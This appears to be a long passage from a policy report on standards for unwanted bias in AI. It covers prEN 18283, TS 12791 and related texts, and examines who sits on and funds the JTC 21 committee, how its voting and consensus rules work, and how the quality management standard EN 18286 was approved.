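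TS 12791 is a technical specification, a more prescriptive type of document that standards bodies use when they have not yet reached consensus or when a subject is still developing. The catalogue entry for the British edition, BSI's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), describes its content as measures and techniques for addressing unwanted bias. Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out in *Standardised bias?* that the specification avoids directly addressing what bias is and how developers should properly mitigate it. Setting a numerical limit would have forced the committee to take a position on both.

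IEEE 7003-2024 is a process standard. The developer keeps a "bias profile", a running record of decisions about bias over the system's life, and identifies early the people who influence the system and those it affects. The developer also considers whether the data represents those people adequately, and watches for changes after release. The developer therefore has to consider the people affected, such as rejected applicants, but still decides what to do.

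NIST SP 1270 treats bias more broadly than most engineering documents do. It divides bias into systemic bias, which comes from institutions and their history; statistical and computational bias; and human bias. Its full title fittingly begins *Towards a Standard*, since the document offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

National bodies have written similar texts. In 2023, the Danish specification DS/PAS 2500-3 recommended a method for identifying biases while designing a system. It assumes that AI will almost inevitably reflect human biases, and advises developers to manage the unwanted ones instead of trying to eliminate all bias. Someone must therefore decide which biases are unwanted.

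### Whose specification?

The same question applies to the European draft, prEN 18283. In a passage that Davis and Schmidt quote, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for "procedures for detecting and addressing biases and potential for proxy discrimination", so its request was already framed in terms of process. CEN-CENELEC's scope for the draft lists "concepts, measures and requirements for assessment and treatment of bias", where "measures" could mean figures to calculate or actions to take. Mittelstadt suggests that the European standards may cover which metrics to use, what records to keep and how to choose the groups to compare.

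The bias within the standard's scope also "includes" any that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by their own specification of what the system is supposed to do. In the AI Act, the provider is roughly the maker of the system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Whether the CV-screening tool is defective when it marks people down for career breaks depends on what its provider specified. If the provider specified that the tool should predict who will still be in the job after two years, and past employees with career breaks tended to leave sooner, the tool is working as specified. The same behaviour is a defect that the provider has to treat if the provider instead specified that the tool should predict job performance and that career breaks must not affect the score, even though the applicants are equally badly off in both cases.

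Starting from the specification makes engineering sense because a tester needs an expected result to compare with the actual one, and the right result varies from job to job. Mittelstadt argues that this variation is why European standards cannot define unwanted bias in general. A written specification also commits the provider before testing. Without one, a provider could wait for the test results and then claim that the tool was always meant to behave that way.

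A specification can itself be biased. TR 24027 lists "requirements bias" among the human sources of unwanted bias, so SC 42 recognised that problems can enter when people decide what a system is for. A developer who checks a system only against its specification will miss these problems. Unwanted bias also differs from unlawful bias. A provider may want the two-year prediction even though it amounts to unjustified indirect discrimination against women, and may not want a harmless preference for CVs with wide margins.

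The scope does not have to lead to that result. The word "includes" allows for other biases, and the phrase "in the context of the AI Act" refers to a law that requires providers to look for bias likely to lead to prohibited discrimination. A provider cannot avoid that duty by writing a specification that suits it. But ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the draft more narrowly, as addressing bias that the provider or deployer does not intend, in line with their specifications. The newsletter was written to explain the standard to outsiders, so developers may read the standard that way too.

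It is also unclear whether "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" means unwanted by both or by either. The two may disagree, for example if the vendor is content with the two-year prediction but an employer who buys the tool objects to its effect on women. Reading the phrase as "either" protects more people, but the provider often writes the specification before it has any customers.

A companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, takes a related approach. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, according to *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry from the Greek standards body ELOT. Providers choose the criteria, but having to state them makes it harder to change them quietly after a bad result. Another draft, prEN 18284, is closer to a measurement standard. ETUC reports that it defines metrics and a method for assessing whether a dataset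 is, among other things, representative and complete. Such a metric could show that women make up too little of the training data, but not whether the tool treats them badly, since a dataset can accurately represent the decisions of employers who treated women badly.

### Where the European draft stands

The bias standard, prEN 18283, is late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the main AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). These included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. In January 2026 experts spent three days in Delft reviewing prEN 18283 and the dataset standard. ETUC reported that they aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry, when drafts open for wider comment.

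A working draft circulated in March. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC used the five-week consultation to propose more guidance on mitigating bias. The German standards institute, DIN, now lists CEN-CENELEC's text as a draft standard, prEN 18283:2026, dated November 2026, which is probably the version for public enquiry. DIN listed CEN-CENELEC's draft on AI cybersecurity the same way earlier in the year, and the enquiry on that draft ran for two months from its publication in May. On a similar timetable, the enquiry on the bias draft would close in mid-December. That would leave about two weeks to deal with the comments and approve the text, so the standard will almost certainly miss the target.

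### Language models and health care

TS 12791 covers classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). This description fits a hiring tool that accepts or rejects people much better than a chatbot that writes job references. If the chatbot calls a man "brilliant" and a woman with the same record "dependable", a tester has no false positive to count and must judge whether one word is worth less than the other. TR 24027 does name some relevant harms, though they are much harder to test for than to name. Mittelstadt's summary of it lists stereotyping people, demeaning them and failing to represent them at all, as well as withholding a job or working less well for them.

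SC 42 has since approved a project on large language models, ISO/IEC 26200. According to ETUC, the plan includes testing methods, "performance assessment criteria", strategies for mitigating bias, security, risk management and applications in several industries. That is a lot for one standard, so bias may not get much space. The performance criteria might set limits or just list things to consider.

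Standards can include measurement requirements for language systems, at least where a tester can say what a good answer looks like. ISO/IEC 23282, a draft on evaluating such systems, contains quantitative metrics and requirements on how to apply them, according to the Finnish standards body SFS (2026). However, it addresses the quality of results, and a language model can score well on average but still work badly for speakers of one dialect.

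NIST dealt with language models earlier, in a 2024 guide to generative AI that treated harmful bias as one of twelve risks. It suggested actions such as continuously monitoring a system's effects on particular groups. In *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*, Oduro (2024) compared the final text with the draft NIST had released for comment and found that the recommended actions on bias had become less specific, including those on participatory methods and on evaluating discrimination. Oduro, a policy analyst at the research institute Data & Society, accepted that the long draft needed cutting but objected to these cuts.

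In health care, SC 42 members were voting in February 2026 on whether to start work on ISO/IEC TS 26312. It would give health organisations guidance on identifying and addressing bias when they buy, introduce and monitor AI systems. The sector had already shown some interest, as the biomedical and health committee is responsible for Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026), the national edition of TR 24027.

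The health project differs from the European draft in two useful ways. It addresses the buyer, who can test a system on its own patients and refuse to pay for it. It also defines the problem by its effect: ETUC's summary describes models that are less accurate for certain demographic groups or have a differential impact that may unfairly disadvantage them. A hospital that found a skin cancer classifier missing more tumours on dark skin could recognise this as bias without consulting the maker's specification. Deciding whether a disadvantage is unfair would still require a judgement about how patients are affected.

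### Full compliance and the same harm

One objection to process standards is that a firm can complete every step and leave the harm in place. For example, the explanation filed by the developer who found an impact ratio of 0.40 does not help the women the tool rejects. An employer who sees that the developer follows a bias standard may also wrongly conclude that the tool has little bias.

The file can still be useful to investigators. Mittelstadt notes that the AI Act lets designated equality bodies obtain a provider's documentation and, if that isn't enough, request tests of the system. If a developer has recorded a ratio of 0.40 and a weak justification, an investigator has a good place to start. But this only helps if an investigator asks for the file, and an applicant who suspects discrimination has to persuade one to ask.

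The more ambitious reply is that fixed limits would be worse, because a limit that suits one use can be nonsense in another. Melanoma is far more common in people with light skin, so a classifier that reported it equally often in every group would be making mistakes in at least one of them. A limit on missed cancers would make more sense there. Davis and Schmidt expect useful guidance to require many documents for different situations. They see a risk that CEN and CENELEC could write something either too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems it has to cover.

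Limits can also conflict with equality law. The simplest way to meet a required impact ratio is to set different pass marks for different groups, which in the United States risks the kind of claim that New Haven lost in *Ricci*. In Europe, the Court of Justice created a similar obstacle in *Kalanke* (1995) when it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in grades where women were under-represented. A limit can also be too lenient. A tool with a ratio of 0.85 would pass a four-fifths clause but could still discriminate unlawfully, and its developer might assume that passing made the tool lawful.

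These arguments are strong against a single number for every high-risk system, but much weaker against a limit for one well-understood use. For example, a developer who has to reduce the share of melanomas missed on dark skin can collect more images of dark skin without having to make anyone else's diagnosis worse. The arguments also don't justify a process clause that lets a developer find a large disparity and do nothing.

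A committee could use the figure to trigger further work instead of treating it as a pass mark. The clause might read, "Where the impact ratio is below 0.80, the provider shall test at least three changes that might raise it, adopt any that does not materially reduce accuracy, and publish its reasons for rejecting the others." Suppose that ignoring career breaks raises the ratio from 0.60 to 0.85 but lowers the share of qualified applicants the tool finds from 80% to 79%. The developer would have to make the change or argue publicly that a loss of one percentage point is material, whereas under the simple process clause it could note the result and carry on.

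This resembles the last step of an American disparate-impact claim, the search for a less harmful alternative. It does not impose a quota, because a tool may stay below 0.80 if no reasonable change improves it. A developer could still test three changes that were bound to fail, so the auditor would need to know enough about hiring tools to suggest better ones.

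## Composition: who has a seat and who pays

A committee would adopt a clause like that only if enough of its members wanted it, and a software company would probably like it less than a trade union would. Arguments about who writes AI standards therefore tend to focus on whether a committee is "balanced", a word people use in several ways.

### Four meanings of balance

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has one of the few formal definitions of balance. It requires accredited bodies to prevent any single interest from dominating. Its usual test is that no interest category, such as producers or users, holds a majority of the votes, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. A committee on hiring tools with 49 software makers, 49 employers who buy the software and two trade unionists would pass the majority test, even though the makers and buyers might agree on nearly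 everything that matters to applicants.

Balance can mean presence (whether every affected group has a representative), numbers (each group's share of the participants), votes (who may vote, and how much each vote counts) or resources (how much time, money and expertise each group can bring). A body can do well on one and badly on another. ETUC, the trade union confederation, takes part in JTC 21 and leads one of its task groups, but it is one organisation on a committee of about 200 people, has no vote, and has far less money than the companies involved.

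### How five bodies allot seats

| Body | Who gets a seat | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Experts appointed by national standards bodies, plus partner and liaison organisations | National standards bodies |
| IEEE, individual projects | Anyone who joins | Individuals who join the ballot |
| FSC | Members, sorted into three chambers | Members, with a third of the votes for each chamber |
| ISO 26000 working group | Up to six experts per country, one for each stakeholder category | National standards bodies, on the final text |
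| Global Network Initiative | Board members from four constituencies | Board members, half of them from companies |

Each national standards body in JTC 21 runs a "mirror committee", which agrees the country's position on a draft. An organisation joins by paying a membership fee to the national body, and a company can join in every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory examined the few mirror committees whose membership is public and found that industry held more than half the places in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Civil society held 4% of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. These figures are more reliable than any for JTC 21 as a whole, though the countries that publish their lists may not be typical.

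EU law tells the European standards bodies to encourage participation by small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. Each of these groups is represented by one organisation. EU officials call these the Annex III organisations, after the part of the regulation that covers them. They can give a favourable or unfavourable opinion on a draft, but the opinion is not part of the ballot and does not affect the outcome, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2024), a set of slides for people who run technical committees. The organisations can still hold office. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible for the drafts on risk and quality management. This role may give it more influence than a vote would while the drafts are still being written.

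The IEEE's individual projects do not require participants to be sent by a national committee, so an engineer in Nairobi can join without a Kenyan committee's backing. The IEEE sorts voters into interest categories, such as producer, user and academic, to stop any one category from dominating a ballot. However, voters choose their own category, and several employees of one company can each join as individuals.

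The FSC's chambers have equal weight regardless of how many members each has, so a hundred more timber companies would only dilute the votes of those already in the economic chamber. Each chamber also divides its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. Otherwise, well-funded European and North American groups could outvote the rest of their chamber.

ISO tried combining national delegations with stakeholder categories for ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility. Each country could nominate only one expert from each of six categories (industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and "service, support, research and others"). This stopped countries from filling their delegations with company engineers, which they can do at JTC 21. The last category was a weak point because it grouped academics with consultants who might work for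 industry. The categories also applied only to drafting, and national bodies kept the final vote.

Companies hold half the constituency seats on the Global Network Initiative's board, and civil society, academics and investors share the other half. Companies cannot outvote the other groups alone, but they need only one ally to do so. Investors in technology shares might side with them on some questions, although they may also worry more than managers do about a censorship scandal.

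### Two counts of JTC 21

Outsiders cannot look up who sits on JTC 21 because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members. Their internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the standards bodies. Two counts of its members exist, and they seem to contradict each other.

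Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC21 members in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others described as members, and checked conference biographies and similar pages. Of the 143 people they found, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and the other 29 fell outside these groups.

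The committee produced the second count itself, through a questionnaire that its inclusiveness task group, led by ETUC, sent to participants in March 2025. According to ETUC, it asked about their country, gender, the interest they represented, their experience, the time they spent, and their familiarity with the AI Act and fundamental rights. Of 195 eligible members and observers, 146 answered, and ETUC cautions that they may not be representative. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission interpreted the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Thirteen months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

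Some of the difference may come from who was counted, because both counts left out enough people that either side could have the majority. If a bare majority of the survey's respondents, 74 of the 146, were from outside industry, the share of all 195 from outside industry could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on the 49 who did not answer. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the LinkedIn search missed 57 of them, and the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%.

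The gaps may not be random, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason than a civil servant to list JTC 21 on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect some people to advertise their membership more than others. The questionnaire may have the opposite bias. It came from a trade union-led task group on inclusiveness, and people who care about that subject were perhaps more likely to fill it in.

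Consultants alone could account for the whole difference. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies because companies are often their clients, but a consultant who attends in her own time, unpaid by any client, could honestly describe herself as independent. Of the 143 people, 78 are on the business side and 65 are not, so the majority would change if only seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent. If all of them did, the share outside industry would be 62%. But some consultants do represent clients, and JTC 21 does not require them to declare publicly who pays them.

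"Civil society" is also a flexible label. When ETUC reported on the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, it named SBS among the civil society organisations present. The label is understandable, because SBS gets its seat under EU law as a representative of societal and small-business interests, but its members are businesses. SBS might count as a counterweight to Microsoft's influence, but perhaps not on the question of what a standard will cost employers to follow.

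The evidence is consistent with a committee split roughly equally between business and everyone else. That is more varied than Corporate Europe Observatory's account suggests, and the Commission is probably right that civil society is better represented than in standards for other product safety laws. But the Commission's "more than half" combines four groups that have no particular reason to agree. A public authority, such as a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud, may want a bias standard that is easy to meet. Civil society alone made up 9% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found.

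A better questionnaire would cover who employs each expert, who pays for their hours on the committee, and whether they have clients with an interest in the text. The answers could be published as totals, without naming anyone.

### One clause under three voting rules

Even a perfect count would not show who would win a vote, because the result also depends on the voting rule. Suppose the 143 people vote on the clause that makes a developer with an impact ratio below 0.80 test three changes. All 78 people from companies and consultancies oppose it, and the other 65 support it. Real companies would not be so united, and JTC 21 does not put its drafts to a vote of individuals, but these assumptions let us compare voting rules while keeping everything else the same.

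If each voter has one vote, the clause loses 65 to 78. The consultants matter most because the clause would pass 72 to 71 if seven of them changed sides.

Suppose people were sorted into three chambers, business, research and civil society, with a third of the votes each, leaving out for now the 29 people who fit none of them. The clause would pass by two-thirds to one-third, because each of the 13 civil society members would have six times the weight of each of the 78 business members. The academics would be the deciding group. If 12 of the 23 turned against the clause, it would lose by 49.3% to 50.7%.

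Which chamber the 29 join can decide the result. If they support the clause, it has a majority in whichever chamber they join. If they oppose it, the clause still passes by two-thirds to one-third when they join the business chamber, but fails by 48% to 52% when they join the research chamber. Equal chambers therefore give consultants a reason to call themselves researchers, and give a lot of power to whoever checks such claims.

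A body could also require a majority within every chamber. Business alone could then block the clause, and seven civil society members could block anything business wanted. This rule protects a small group from a standard it thinks harmful, but does not help it get a stricter one.

At JTC 21, countries cast the votes. Suppose the 143 people belong to 11 national committees of 13 people each, and each country votes as most of its committee wishes. If the 65 supporters are spread evenly, ten committees have six each and one has five, so supporters are a minority in every committee and the clause loses 11 to 0. If the same 65 are distributed so that nine committees have seven each and two have one each, the clause wins 9 to 2.

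| Rule | Votes for the clause | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 65 people | 78 people |
| Equal chambers, without the 29 | 67% | 33% |
| National votes, supporters spread evenly | 0 countries | 11 countries |
| National votes, supporters concentrated in nine countries | 9 countries | 2 countries |

Actual mirror committees vary in size and seek consensus before voting, so a divided committee may abstain. The result also depends on population, so in the example, nine small countries could vote for the clause and still lose to two large ones. According to ETUC, when CEN and CENELEC put the draft standard on quality management to a public enquiry, too few national bodies supported it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population.

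National voting favours organisations that can place people in many countries, which a multinational with branches across Europe can do much more easily than a charity with one office in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei and two from Amazon, together about a quarter of the 54 corporate representatives. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees also regularly lead at least three national delegations. They must present the position their mirror committee has agreed, so this does not give Microsoft three votes, but they help form that position.

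ANEC, the European consumer body for standardisation, has started to organise in the same way. In February 2025 it set up an AI task force of nine members from eight countries. ETUC reported that the aim was to prepare them to join their national mirror committees, where they can influence a vote, as ANEC cannot. The task force is a small start, but its members could make some difference in committees where few people do the work.

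### The cost of a seat

Membership fees and flights to committee meetings are minor expenses for a large technology company, but they can keep others away, since experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs. The time required is a greater burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting everyone's feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents. The draft on quality management alone received 1,288 comments during its public enquiry, and the working group set aside five days in London in March 2026 to deal with the disputed ones. People could join online to avoid the airfare, but they still needed to be free for all five days.

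Membership lists overstate how many people take part. National AI committees can have more than a hundred members on paper, but an officer on one estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Low participation can favour civil society, because one well-prepared trade unionist may do more than ten company employees who never open the drafts, though somebody has to pay for that preparation.

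The EU partly funds the standards work of the four Annex III organisations. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman these figures for its average yearly grants, which cover all of the organisations' standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Interest | EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk and quality management |
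| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mainly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

That comes to about €4.2 million a year. If a full-time specialist costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's grant would pay for three specialists to cover every European standard that affects workers, with a little left for travel.

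An official evaluation of EU standardisation policy concluded that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs. However, an organisation that can afford to follow only one working group has low costs, so a grant can cover them in full even though it is absent from the other groups. The Commission acknowledges in its reply that the four still struggle with long procedures, the expense of taking part and a shortage of people with the right skills.

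Smaller sums come from elsewhere. StandICT, an EU-funded scheme, pays individual experts to work on standards. Its next call for applications will focus on AI, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission gives CEN and CENELEC grants that they can use to hire experts where the committee lacks skills or a range of interests. A charitable foundation, the European AI & Society Fund, paid for ANEC's task force. These arrangements help, but most of them end with a project, while a standard can take years to write and needs revision afterwards. Relying heavily on the Commission is also awkward, because it wants the AI standards finished soon and the groups it funds may have good reasons to ask for another round of changes. Nothing suggests that the Commission has used the money to discourage such requests.

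Access also varies by country. The High-Level Forum on Standardisation's *Annexes survey results* (2024) reports that eight of the 14 EU governments that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society groups or academics take part in national standards work. Fixing this would cost little and would matter more for JTC 21 than another seat in Brussels, because the national committees control the votes.

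The international committee, SC 42, is harder still to take part in. The four Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend, and Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part there too would mean doubling their resources. When SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter on AI standards could go, so they reported on the meeting from its documents. Data on who attends are old. A 2004 study of ISO found that industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. JTC 21 adopts some of SC 42's standards, so a trade union that can afford only the European meetings may first see a text when most of it is settled.

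Attempts to speed up the work can widen the gap between those who can afford to take part and those who can't. ETUC reported that CEN and CENELEC wanted the small groups finishing the most delayed drafts to consist of experts who were already active. That is sensible if the aim is to finish quickly, because a newcomer would need months to catch up, but it also favours those who could afford to be active already.

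The Commission has a reasonable case for a strong industry presence. Companies know how their systems work and will have to follow the standard. At Copenhagen, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission also rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Under those rules, members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Expertise justifies giving companies seats, probably many of them. But it does not justify letting consultants keep their clients' names secret, and disclosure would not require anyone to leave. Knowing how a hiring tool works also does not qualify someone to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable.

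### People who belong to no organisation

More money for the existing groups would still leave some people out. A woman whom a hiring tool rejects because of a career break, for example, is not a customer of the company that made the tool, so a consumer group may not see her as its concern. She is not an employee of the firm that turned her down either, and trade union members are mostly people with jobs. Both groups might still take up her case, but neither exists to do so. Someone whom a public authority wrongly flags for benefit fraud is in a similar position.

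Other organisations at JTC 21 fill some of these gaps. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, deals with discrimination directly, and the 5Rights Foundation works on children's rights online. Their staff can describe patterns across many complaints, which a single rejected applicant could not. But they learn mostly about people who complained, and many applicants never find out that software rejected them.

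Anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry, through the national standards body and without joining it. In practice, they have to hear about the enquiry, then obtain and read a technical draft before the deadline, which ETUC warns can be earlier in some countries than in others. By then, the working group has made most of the important choices.

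A committee could go to such people earlier and pay them for their time. Twenty recent job applicants could not judge whether a sampling method was sound, but they could say whether they would prefer a tool that wrongly rejects fewer people or one that explains its rejections. They could also point out problems the engineers had missed, such as a form that disadvantages applicants with gaps in their CVs. Twenty people would not represent all applicants, and nobody would have elected them, so the committee should consider their answers but make the decision itself.

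The closest thing so far was an online workshop on the risk management standard in April 2025, run by JTC 21's inclusiveness task group and the British AI Standards Hub. According to ETUC, the draft's editors explained its structure and civil society participants from several countries gave their views. Attendance was by invitation, so a rejected applicant could have joined only if the organisers already knew about her.

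## Consensus: how a text is drafted, contested and approved

People with a seat at JTC 21 settle on a text by consensus, which, as officially defined, does not require everyone to agree. In everyday use, the word suggests that everyone is content. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis that draws partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, also describes consensus as everyone having to agree.

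### What counts as consensus

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page for national standards bodies, defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes. Consensus allows some negative votes, but not sustained opposition on a substantial issue from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A lone expert therefore cannot prevent consensus, and neither can someone who later drops their objection. If every trade union objected to a clause on hiring tools, that ought to prevent consensus, but the committee's chair decides whether it does.

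A majority can outvote the other side without trying to satisfy it. Whether a text is a compromise depends on what it contains, even if the committee never reaches consensus on it. For example, if one side wants a minimum impact ratio of 0.80 and the other wants no limit, a clause that requires further testing below 0.80 is a compromise. A committee can also reach consensus without compromise if one side persuades the other or wears it down.

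CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) requires the chair to seek unanimity first and then consensus. If both fail, the national bodies can decide by majority, and the committee records any sustained opposition, including from non-voting partner organisations. An expert who expects to lose that vote has a reason to compromise before it is held.

### From work item to formal vote

A standard starts as a work item, a project with a title, a scope and target dates. At least five national bodies must commit to taking part. From then on, a "standstill" normally stops national bodies from publishing a new standard of their own on the same subject. If the Spanish standards body wanted to publish a stricter bias standard while JTC 21 was still debating prEN 18283, it would need permission from the Technical Board, on which every national body has a delegate.

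A working group writes the draft. National bodies and observer organisations appoint its experts, but those appointed by national bodies serve in a personal capacity and do not have to defend a national position. The convenor runs the group and, with its agreement, judges whether it has reached consensus. The Commission checks the drafts it has requested before they go to public enquiry.

The enquiry lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a national body asks for more time beforehand. National bodies comment and vote on the draft, and the committee has to decide how to handle each comment. In JTC 21, the draft's editor proposes an answer to every comment, and participants who disagree can file a "reconsideration request" for discussion at a meeting.

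The formal vote takes another eight weeks. National bodies can approve, reject or abstain, but they cannot attach conditions, and they must justify a rejection. After approval, the committee can correct editorial errors but can change technical content only in exceptional cases. National bodies then normally have six months to adopt the standard as their own and withdraw any of their existing standards that conflict with it.

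If the enquiry on the bias standard, prEN 18283, opened in November 2026, these periods mean the European vote cannot close before late January 2027, even if some countries stop taking comments in December.

### The thresholds

CEN ran the ballots on the quality management standard. Under its rules, a draft needs at least 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the votes after weighting them by country.

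For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice.

| Count | Votes needed if every member votes | Population needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 members | 19 | 408 million of 628 million |
| The 29 members from the EU, Norway and Iceland | 16 | 297 million of 456 million |

If the 29 approve a draft, it passes regardless of how the full membership votes. If they reject it but the full membership approves it, the members discuss the matter and the 29 make the final decision, according to CEN's *Voting policy*. CEN adopted this method after a 2022 change in EU law, which the Commission wanted in order to limit undue influence from outside Europe. The method stops countries such as Britain and Turkey from pushing a text through, but companies from outside Europe can still take part. Microsoft, for example, can do so through its staff in Ireland, and Ireland's vote counts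 in full.

The population rule helps large countries. If all 29 countries vote, Germany, France and Austria can together block a draft that the other 26 support, because those three have 35.3% of the population.

Abstentions lower the number of votes needed. If ten of the 29 countries abstain, 11 votes are enough, as long as those 11 countries have a large enough combined population. CEN expects a national body to abstain when it cannot reach consensus at home. The vote is supposed to confirm that interested parties agree, but it may therefore leave out the countries where companies and trade unions disagree most.

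### How EN 18286 passed

The quality management standard was the first of the requested AI Act standards to reach a public enquiry. It covers the procedures providers use to keep their systems in line with the Act. After the Commission's request in May 2023, JTC 21 had to decide whether to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI published that December. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to reuse it. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, objected that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act dealt with products.

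They also disagreed about the meaning of risk. The Commission pointed out that risk in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the first meaning, a company could weigh the harm to wrongly rejected job applicants against its own profits. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a European standard for the Act also cannot let providers pick from a list of controls, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows.

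JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, following the international standard where it fitted and departing from it elsewhere. The dispute delayed the start by more than a year, and the work item won approval only in October 2024. In June 2025 the committee held an internal ballot. A trade union task force met on 13 June to agree on joint comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*.

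The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the draft failed on both criteria, population and number of votes. Fewer than 55% of the countries that voted for or against it were in favour, so the opposition was not limited to a few large countries.

The working group then held its five-day meeting on the disputed comments in London in March. The enquiry had produced 1,288 comments. Working eight hours a day, the group would have had less than two minutes for each, so it cannot have discussed most of them properly.

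The dates leave no room for a second public enquiry, which the committee could have held, so people outside the committee who had commented on the first version had no public enquiry in which to comment on the second. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC, and this time the text passed. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition on 23 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the European edition a week later. The Commission cited the European edition in the EU's Official Journal in October.

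The two scope statements show some of what changed. The enquiry draft covered defining, implementing, maintaining and improving a quality management system. The later scope leaves out improvement and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems or put them into service.

The revised draft was approved less than five months after the first one failed, which suggests that the revision met many of the objections. But national bodies were not entirely free to vote as they chose on the revision. CEN expects a body that voted no at the enquiry to do so again only if the committee rejected its comments or fundamentally changed the text. A body that voted yes needs a reason for switching to no, such as a substantial change to the draft. If a standard fails because of a vote that breaks this policy, the committee's secretary contacts the national body to discuss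 changing its vote.

### Where influence enters

National bodies vote late in the process, when they can only approve or reject a text that a small number of people have written. Much of the influence therefore lies in the drafting.

A company that supplies the first draft sets the text that everyone else has to argue against. It can offer its internal policy as the starting point, and international standards can also serve as starting points on a larger scale. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards in preparation at JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Seven of the ISO/IEC texts had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies. The Microsoft employee who edited ISO/IEC 42001 internationally also edited it at JTC 21. Editors cannot impose a text, but they propose the answer to each comment, and anyone who dislikes the answer has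 to contest it.

Experts from the same company can make an opinion look more widely held than it is. Because experts serve in a personal capacity, seven who turned out to share a line manager could each speak as an individual. Camille Dornier of the consumer organisation BEUC saw experts defend comments from colleagues at the same company who represented other countries. Meetings identify people only by name and country, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's affiliations. A convenor who does not know that experts are colleagues may sincerely mistake their agreement for consensus.

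Companies can also target national committees. In 2006 ISO and the IEC adopted a standard for office documents that IBM supported. Microsoft's rival format, OOXML, failed at first but became a second standard two years later, after winning 75% of the participating members' votes in a fast-track procedure. Gornet reports accusations of vote-buying and of packing committees. Whether or not these are true, a company has the same incentive wherever it can join a national committee by paying a fee.

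Being able to keep up with the work matters at least as much as having more experts. Gornet found in interviews that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find time and money and are often frustrated. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) draws on earlier research to describe the same pattern in standards work generally. The risk management draft drew more than 400 reconsideration requests, according to ETUC. For a draft on transparency and human oversight, the editor circulated answers in December, participants had until 4 January to contest them, and the group reviewed the requests on 7 and 9 January. This schedule favours teams, which can divide up the work over Christmas, over experts working alone, who have to choose which comments to abandon.

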